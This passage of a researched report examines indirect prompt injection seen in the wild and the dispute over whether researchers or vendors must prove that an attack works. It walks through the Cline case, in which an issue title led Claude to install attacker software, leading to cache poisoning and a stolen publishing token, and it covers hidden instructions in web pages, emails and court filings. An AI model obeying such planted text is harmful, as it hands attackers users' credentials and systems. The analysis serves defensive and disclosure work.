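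The most serious of these cases was a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake comments. It contained 24 hidden versions of an instruction meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the page. A real scammer evidently thought this was worth the effort. But Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten injections that the security company verified after searching live sites for four common phrases. Their aims included financial fraud and the theft of access keys. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took the reuse of wording across several sites as a sign of organised tooling. That inference is weak,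 because people also copy wording for pranks and copyright notices. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of all injections, including those kinds.

All of these searches relied on familiar phrases, so they were best at finding crude attacks. A careful attacker would avoid such phrases, and the laboratory tests on memory suggest that text without an obvious command is much harder for detectors to catch. Google acknowledged that its method could miss uncommon wording. The scans show that crude attempts are real and rare, but they are much weaker evidence that skilled attempts don't exist.

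Later reports in 2026 suggest that attackers were becoming more interested in money. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that in July the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to get AI agents to make cryptocurrency payments. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for attacking AI agents in this way.

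### Cline: from a researcher's report to a real attack

Cline is an open-source coding assistant developed on GitHub. On 21 December 2025, its developers set up Anthropic's Claude to read and answer every new "issue", a public message reporting a bug or requesting a change. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run commands on the machine that handled it.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed that the title of each issue went straight into Claude's prompt. In *Clinejection* (2026), Khan explained how an attacker could get from there to Cline's users:

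1. The attacker opens an issue whose title leads Claude to install the attacker's software on the machine.
2. The software floods a cache, a store of reusable files that this machine shares with the one that builds Cline's nightly release. GitHub then discards the legitimate files, and the attacker puts altered ones in their place.
3. The nightly build loads the altered files, which send the attacker the credentials for publishing Cline.

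Those credentials could also publish ordinary releases. Khan tested the first step of the attack on a copy of Cline's repository, and Claude followed the instructions in the title every time.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February but received only a ticket number. Khan made the flaw public on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026).

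Somebody had already used the flaw in Cline before Khan's post. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown user had opened the issue on 28 January, 12 days before the post, with a title based on Khan's tests. Khan had a public copy of the repository, which anyone watching Khan's account could have found. Khan had also noticed that Cline's nightly builds failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and released.

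On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan to say they had working credentials for publishing Cline. Khan passed this on. The next day Cline replied that it had replaced all of its publishing credentials, audited every release since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones, so users did not need to do anything. But Cline had deleted the wrong token, and the stolen one still worked. The company had checked a page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the stolen one.

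At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It was identical to the previous version except that it also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the user's computer. The security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later (Likhith 2026, *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*). Cline published a clean version and withdrew the bad one about eight hours after its release. It then told Khan that he had been right to question its replacement of the credentials.

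People and automated systems downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times. This doesn't give the number of victims, since build servers download packages repeatedly. In a report collected in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, the security company Socket put the program's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours, so 4,000 is roughly what Cline would get in eight hours on an ordinary day. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack did not affect Cline's editor extensions, which had over five million installations.

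Experts disagreed about the harm. Likhith called OpenClaw a persistent foothold because it can run in the background with wide access to the computer. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs considered the overall impact low, since OpenClaw isn't malicious and the altered version of Cline didn't install or start OpenClaw's background service. If Plate is right, most of the dangers Likhith listed would have needed a further step. Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had leaked.

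Bargury thinks the attacker was probably a bug hunter making a point, partly because the same account had just probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such tests. That would explain why the payload was mild, although the attacker could have used the same token to ship malware. Whatever the motive, this was an attack in the wild, because the person took credentials without Cline's permission and put software on strangers' computers.

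The link between the issue and the stolen token is still an inference. Khan wrote that the issue automation was the most obvious route in, not a proven one. The evidence is the recovered issue, the odd build failures and the timing, which together make a strong case.

Several of the usual rebuttals fail here. No user had to cooperate, because Claude processed each issue automatically, and Cline was really running this setup. The proof of concept was tested on a copy, but an attacker used it on the original within four weeks. A vendor could fairly answer that Cline had given Claude far too much power, and that the shared cache and the mishandled token caused most of the damage. This fits Thacker's view that injection is usually just the delivery mechanism.

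### Phishing emails and court filings

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the email security company Barracuda found phishing messages designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Barracuda found them in early October 2026, two weeks before Sublime Security saw its invoice fraud emails with invisible text. The emails show what the senders hoped to do, but only the recipient's employer or the assistant's vendor can find out whether an assistant followed the instructions.

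On 24 July 2026, a plaintiff without a lawyer filed a motion in Connecticut's Superior Court containing tiny white text on a white background, according to Techdirt. The text told any AI model reviewing the motion to agree with it and to help reverse a clerk's earlier refusal. The judge noticed and ordered the plaintiff to explain why the court should not impose sanctions. The plaintiff hid more text in the reply and in filings on the morning of the hearing.

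The plaintiff in the Connecticut case told the judge that the hidden instructions were an "audit" to find out whether the court was really reading the filings, and that the later hidden messages were jokes. A security researcher might describe a test in much the same way, but would normally tell the target about it. The plaintiff gained nothing from the hidden text. Earlier in the year, lawyers had tried the same trick in a Brazilian labour court, which fined them. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that white-on-white text is an old way of deceiving search engines.

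### What "no evidence of exploitation" is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has exploited a flaw, and the vendor searches its records and finds nothing. If the records would reveal nine out of ten attacks, the chance falls to about 1%. If they would reveal only one in ten, it falls to about 9%. A vendor that reports no exploitation without saying what it searched makes it hard to judge how likely it was to find an attack.

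Microsoft could search the mailboxes it hosts for EchoLeak emails, and a SearchLeak attack would have sent an unusual link to Microsoft's servers. Customers could see less, because Microsoft's tool for finding suspicious AI links in email covers only up to 30 days of raw data. A customer who used it to look for related activity when Aim published EchoLeak in June 2025 could have searched back only to mid-May, although the flaw had been open since at least January.

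According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants*, Microsoft has warned that attackers can manipulate an AI system while "leaving little or no obvious trace", and that attempts can go unnoticed without proper logging. Microsoft was advising customers, but the warning applies equally to its statements about its own products.

Grafana Labs would not normally see attacks on customers' own servers. Noma argued that an attack like GrafanaGhost would look like normal activity unless a company monitored its AI closely. If so, the lack of reports from those customers proves little. But the difficulty of detecting attacks is not evidence that they happened, and this attack may have been easier to spot than Noma suggested. Its planted text was in searchable logs, and the victim's browser would have contacted an unfamiliar server. A customer that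 kept old logs and records of web traffic could check both if it knew what to look for.

Cline's letter of 11 February shows how a sincere denial can mislead. Cline had checked for unauthorised releases and correctly found none. It had not established whether anyone had stolen the credentials needed to publish one, and six days later someone used stolen credentials to do so. Most vendors' statements likewise cover only the harm the vendor checked for, up to the date of the check.

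Outsiders could reconstruct the Cline attack because it began on a public website and a public archive had kept a copy of the deleted issue. Nobody outside Microsoft and its customers could do the same for an attack emailed to a company mailbox. This is partly why the public record contains more attacks on open-source projects and websites than on private inboxes.

### Which attacks are real so far

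By early December 2026, the public evidence for different kinds of injection ranged from a completed attack to none at all:

| Kind of attack | Strongest public evidence | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Text that makes an automated coding agent run a stranger's software | Cline, January and February 2026 | Stolen credentials and an altered release with about 4,000 downloads |
| Promotional notes in an assistant's memory | 50 prompts from 31 companies | Effect not measured |
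| Web pages that tell agents to pay or to approve a scam | Live pages found by Unit 42 and Zscaler | No confirmed success against an advertisement checker |
| Hidden instructions in fraudulent emails | Messages found by Barracuda and Sublime Security | No confirmed success |
| Hidden instructions in court filings | Cases in Connecticut and Brazil | The courts noticed |
| Theft of a user's mail or files through an office assistant | Demonstrations such as EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak | No known victims |
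| A calendar entry that makes a desktop assistant run code | LayerX's demonstration | No known victims |

The theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is left out of this table because Binance's account mentions no planted text that a model obeyed, although the thieves did use one of Binance's internal AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they first took over an engineer's computer with malware hidden in a coding test, then used that computer and the AI tool to reach two more developers. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that none of the other steps had needed an AI model.

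The theft suggests that attacks like EchoLeak may really be rare partly because skilled criminals can still get in by deceiving people. Google similarly argued that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that they had found injection difficult and AI systems unreliable at carrying out their instructions. It expected this to change as AI systems become more capable and attackers automate more of their work.

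## Who has to show that an attack would work

Nobody has publicly identified a victim of an attack like EchoLeak, so vendors mostly have to judge an injection report by the researcher's demonstration. The proof required depends on what the researcher wants. A bounty usually requires more proof than a CVE. A demonstration alone does not trigger the European Union's new duty to report exploited flaws.

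### What bounty programmes pay for

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer versions of Copilot, offers $100 to $30,000 for flaws with a "direct and demonstrable impact" on customers' security. The flaw must be reproducible on the latest version, though Microsoft doesn't say how often the attack has to work. Microsoft normally pays nothing for flaws that need "extensive or unlikely user actions". It doesn't define "unlikely", and it decides at its sole discretion. Needing one click probably doesn't rule a flaw out, because the programme pays for the severity grade that includes one-click data theft.

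Microsoft pays according to how well the researcher documents the flaw. For an information leak rated Critical, it pays $12,000 if the report is complete and $1,200 if it isn't. In *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, Microsoft employee Lynn Miyashita said that a video, screenshots or written steps would serve as a proof of concept. Her colleague Andrew Paverd said that Microsoft first tries to reproduce the problem itself and may go back to the researcher with questions. Microsoft now also asks for the conversation ID, a code that identifies the chat, which presumably lets its staff find the researcher's session in their records.

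Google launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025, as Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. It excludes what Google calls content-related issues, where the problem is only what the model says, but a prompt injection that does damage can qualify. OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions two of Google's examples, in which planted text makes Google Home unlock a door or sends an attacker a summary of someone's email. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* is therefore misleading in reporting that prompt injections were out of scope.

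FireTail's calendar attack on Gemini would probably still earn no reward, because it changed only what Gemini told the user. Rehberger's false notes in Gemini's memory are more likely to earn one, because Google now covers persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment. Neither Google's announcement nor the press reports mention a minimum success rate. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI reports before the new programme, the reward depended on "the impact and the probability of the attack scenario", so an unlikely attack could earn less without failing a fixed test.

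OpenAI does set a fixed test in its Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened on 25 March 2026 for problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers attacks in which an outsider's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, if this is reproducible at least 50% of the time. It excludes jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. OpenAI may move reports between this programme and its older security bounty, but it stated the 50% figure only for the new one. Rehberger's first report on ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI closed in 2024 as a safety issue, might have qualified for the new programme.

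### An attack that works 1% of the time

Suppose an injection succeeds in 1% of attempts. It falls far short of OpenAI's 50%. But an attacker could email it to 300 people who each ask their assistant for one summary. Each attempt fails with probability 0.99, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The attacker can expect about three victims.

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 attempts, if the attempts are independent. That assumption is reasonable if the 1% comes from random variation in the model's output. It is wrong if the injected text always works on 1% of users' setups and never on the rest. In that case, sending 300 emails to one person has the same 1% chance of success as sending one. Sending one email each to 300 people chosen at random still gives about 95%, but 300 employees with identical settings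 may all be safe or all be exposed.

The assumption also fails if the vendor can detect attempts. If the vendor notices 2% of failed attempts and blocks the attack as soon as it notices one, the chance of succeeding before the block is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02), or about 34%, however many emails the attacker is willing to send. An attacker who learns from failures and improves the wording would do better than these figures suggest.

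Small tests can mislead both researchers and vendors. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement how many attempts the 50% refers to. If a researcher makes ten attempts, an attack that works half the time will succeed fewer than five times in 38% of such tests, and one that works 30% of the time will succeed at least five times in 15% of them. A vendor that tries an attack with a 1% success rate ten times will see no successes 90% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. To rule out rates above 1%, the vendor would need about 300 failures in a row.

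A 50% rule is defensible as a condition for payment. It saves staff from investigating flukes, and it makes fixes easy to check, whereas checking a fix for an attack that works 1% of the time takes hundreds of runs. But it would be a poor way to decide which attacks are dangerous. A better measure would combine the success rate with how hard it is to try again. Planted emails are easy to repeat, but SquareX's demonstration depended on someone loading a malicious extension by hand, and few attackers could persuade 300 people to do that.

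### Who can overrule a vendor on a CVE

The CVE Program authorises several kinds of organisation to issue CVEs, including many vendors, which issue them for their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, give the vendor the first opportunity to issue one. If the researcher has published the flaw and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root finds one, it must have somebody else issue the CVE. If the flaw is still private and the vendor denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. This gives researchers who want a second opinion a reason to publish.

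The standard of proof is lower than for a bounty. The issuer needs only "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability and should issue a CVE if it can't decide after a good-faith effort. It may not refuse solely because the product uses AI. There is no required success rate. But the CVE Program also advises issuers on what to treat as a vulnerability, and some of this advice helps vendors:

| CVE Program's advice | Earlier dispute | Whom it favours |
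|---|---|---|
| Behaviour with no security impact is not a vulnerability | Russell's extraction of Copilot's system prompt | Microsoft |
| Surprising security behaviour under default settings is a vulnerability | Outside content writing to ChatGPT's memory, which was on by default | Rehberger |
| A well-documented setting that an authorised user changed is not a vulnerability | Desktop Commander with permission prompts off | Anthropic, if it is right about the setting |
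| Getting past an inherently imperfect detector is not normally a vulnerability | Noma's wording that defeated the model's guardrails in Grafana | Grafana Labs on the guardrails, but not on the faulty image check |

These recommendations leave room for judgement, so the last column gives only the likelier reading. For example, LayerX could argue that Anthropic had not documented what happens when a user combines a calendar with a tool that runs commands.

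If a researcher wins a dispute, MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the programme's secretariat, can issue the CVE as a last resort. MITRE says such cases are common with companies that issue CVEs only above a certain level of risk, a threshold known as a "bug bar", which is also Paverd's term for Microsoft's severity criteria. Winning the dispute doesn't move the request up the queue. MITRE checks "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence, a much less demanding check than rerunning the attack. In one case that the CVE Board discussed, another organisation disputed a vendor's decision on a researcher's behalf and eventually published the CVE itself.

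A CVE does not settle a dispute over a reported attack. The CVE Program has long accepted that people define vulnerabilities differently, writing in an older page, *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, that "one person’s vulnerability is another person’s security hardening opportunity". Under an earlier version of the program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a record could carry a "disputed" tag if its issuer would not act on a valid objection. Such a tag shows readers that there is a disagreement but does not resolve it.

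Vendors now have more control over severity scores. NIST used to add its own score to every CVE in its database, but since April 2026 it no longer routinely does so when the issuer has supplied one. NIST (2026) attributes the change to a 263% rise in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. NIST did give SearchLeak a separate score in June, but cases where NIST and the vendor publish different scores should become rarer. Anyone can ask NIST for a second score, though somebody first has to notice that the vendor's looks wrong.

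AI companies now also report vulnerabilities themselves. The CVE Program has temporarily allowed OpenAI and Anthropic to issue CVEs for flaws that their models find in certain software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Under the program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, such companies must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate it. They must not issue a CVE if the only vulnerable installation is unsupported or has no real security relevance. The companies therefore have to answer much the same objection that vendors raise against injection reports, that the setup is unrealistic.

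### The European reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. The duty covers apps and computer programs as well as devices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the duty also applies to products already on the market. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, states in its factsheet *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) that it applies partly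 to organisations that support open-source software.

Desktop programs such as Comet and Claude Desktop easily fit this description. Hosted assistants are harder to classify. In July the Commission published non-binding guidance that, according to the consultancy Thomas Murray, explains when cloud processing counts as part of a product and when it is an outside service. The servers behind an assistant's phone app probably count as part of the product, but the status of an assistant available only through a website is less clear.

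A researcher's demonstration does not start the reporting deadline under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Brombach (2026), in *CRA Reporting*, quotes the Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused the flaw without the system owner's permission. Researchers who attack their own test accounts are not malicious and have the owner's permission. As far as anyone knows, GrafanaGhost and EchoLeak would therefore not have been reportable. An attack like the one on Cline probably would be if the company fell under the Act, at least as a severe incident, because it ended with altered software on users' computers.

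The duty requires vendors to report what they know, but not to look for attacks. According to the consultancy Star, a manufacturer counts as aware once an initial assessment gives it a "reasonable degree of certainty", so a vendor that never searches its logs may never count as aware. Outsiders will not see the notifications, which the Commission says go to a national response team and to ENISA, although Brombach describes them as public reports. The duty helps with these disputes mainly by making vendors' denials about covered products slightly more trustworthy than before. A vendor that knows of an attack and publicly denies it must now either contradict what it has told the authorities or break the law by not reporting it.

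### The case for making researchers prove it

Vendors and volunteers have too few people to investigate every claim. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on 30 July for which more than 700 people registered. Notes from it describe a sharp rise in work as people use AI to find flaws. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and invented findings. Ken Williams of the software company Broadcom said outsiders sometimes report flaws months after a company has found them itself. A weak report is easy to produce and may take hours to dismiss, so it is fair to ask its author to do more of the work.

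The researcher also starts with the best evidence, because only the researcher knows exactly which text, request and settings produced the result. Recording them takes minutes. Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, told the forum that reports should include a proof of concept, tests and, where possible, a proposed fix. Researchers can meet that standard without the vendor's logs.

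Security companies gain publicity from alarming reports even if the vendor later rebuts them. Noma's account of GrafanaGhost, for example, stayed in the press longer than Grafana Labs' reply. Requiring companies to prove each step of an attack before publishing would remove some of that advantage, which strengthens the argument for the requirement.

Security teams have long asked reporters to show that an attack crosses a security boundary, since almost any program behaves oddly if someone tries hard enough. Paverd said that Microsoft acts immediately on an injection that can harm other users, but asks whether one that only makes the AI behave "slightly differently" meets the bar. Without such a test, people could report any odd chatbot answer as a security problem.

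There is a strong case for requiring researchers to show that an attack works at all, but a weaker one for requiring them to show that it matters, because they often can't get the evidence that vendors ask for.

### The case for making vendors disprove it

Microsoft excludes attacks that rely on "unlikely user actions", but a researcher can only guess how likely an action is. Microsoft can look up how often people ask Copilot to summarise a stranger's document or follow a link into a chat. Similarly, Anthropic was in a much better position than LayerX to estimate how many users had the setup that LayerX's attack needed.

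Google has acknowledged that such records are useful. Kotsovinos and Flynn tell people to report content problems through a button in the product, because it captures details such as "user context and model version" that Google's teams need to diagnose them. An outsider who reports an injection has few of these details and may not know which model answered.

Researchers also can't test an attack on the people it would harm. Microsoft asks them to create test accounts and avoid harming customers' data. These rules are sensible, but they mean that researchers set the conditions of every legitimate demonstration. If a vendor with such rules rejects a demonstration as artificial, it is objecting to a condition it imposed. Researchers could recruit volunteers to see how people respond to planted text, but that takes time, and most independent bug hunters could not pay for a study like Anthropic's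 on permission prompts.

The security company Zafran points out that a vulnerability, in the traditional sense, has steps that anyone can reproduce, whereas the same prompt can make a model produce different outputs. A vendor may also replace the model between the researcher's test and its own. Microsoft accepts only flaws that are reproducible on the latest version, so an update could invalidate a report even if nobody has fixed the cause. The vendor is better placed to measure a low success rate because it can run hundreds of trials on its own servers and knows which version it is testing.

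Taken too far, this argument would require vendors to prove that an attack can never work. After 300 failed attempts, a vendor can conclude only that the attack probably works less than 1% of the time with that wording, and the researcher can always propose another. Vendors would also have to spend the most time on the vaguest reports. It is reasonable to expect a vendor to investigate only after the researcher has shown, in a way that staff can follow, that the attack worked at least once.

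### Ways of dividing the work

The arguments on both sides concern different facts, and no single party can establish all of them cheaply. One way to divide the work would be to assign each fact to whoever can find it out most easily:

| Fact in dispute | Who should show it | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The planted text caused the harm | Researcher | Uncut recording, settings, and the number of attempts and successes |
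| What the assistant did in that session | Vendor | Its own log of the session, including the model version and any warning |
| How common the setup and the user's request are | Vendor | Usage figures, even rough ones |
| Whether anyone has exploited it | Vendor | What it searched, and for which dates |

Parts of this already exist. Microsoft asks researchers for a conversation ID, which links their evidence to its own, but it doesn't promise to share what it finds. Under the CVE Program's pilot, AI companies should record the configurations and permissions an attack depends on, and use their models to judge whether the issue is likely to matter in real installations. The pilot covers their reports on other people's software, so it doesn't require them to publish such details about their own assistants.

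In October 2025 the CVE Board (2025), which includes people from vendors such as Microsoft and security firms such as CrowdStrike, discussed records that remain disputed indefinitely. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others preferred to keep both views on the record and let readers judge by their own circumstances. Keeping both views takes less work but helps little when the parties disagree about what happened, as Noma and Grafana Labs did. The board also reviewed a draft guide to when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE, which could prevent some disputes.

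At the July forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend longer working out whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to fix it. That is a good reason to fix flaws like Gemini's tag characters or Grafana's image check without settling the question first, because the repair was small and would have taken little away from users. It doesn't work for Claude's ability to pass instructions from a calendar to a tool that runs commands, because a complete fix would remove a feature that people want. In such cases, the vendor needs to know how likely the attack is before deciding what to give up.

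None of these proposals has a neutral party rerun the attack. Researchers have informally arranged similar tests. SquareX, for example, asked three outsiders to repeat its attack on Comet. To rerun an attack on a hosted assistant, a tester would need the vendor to keep the old model, instructions and filters available.
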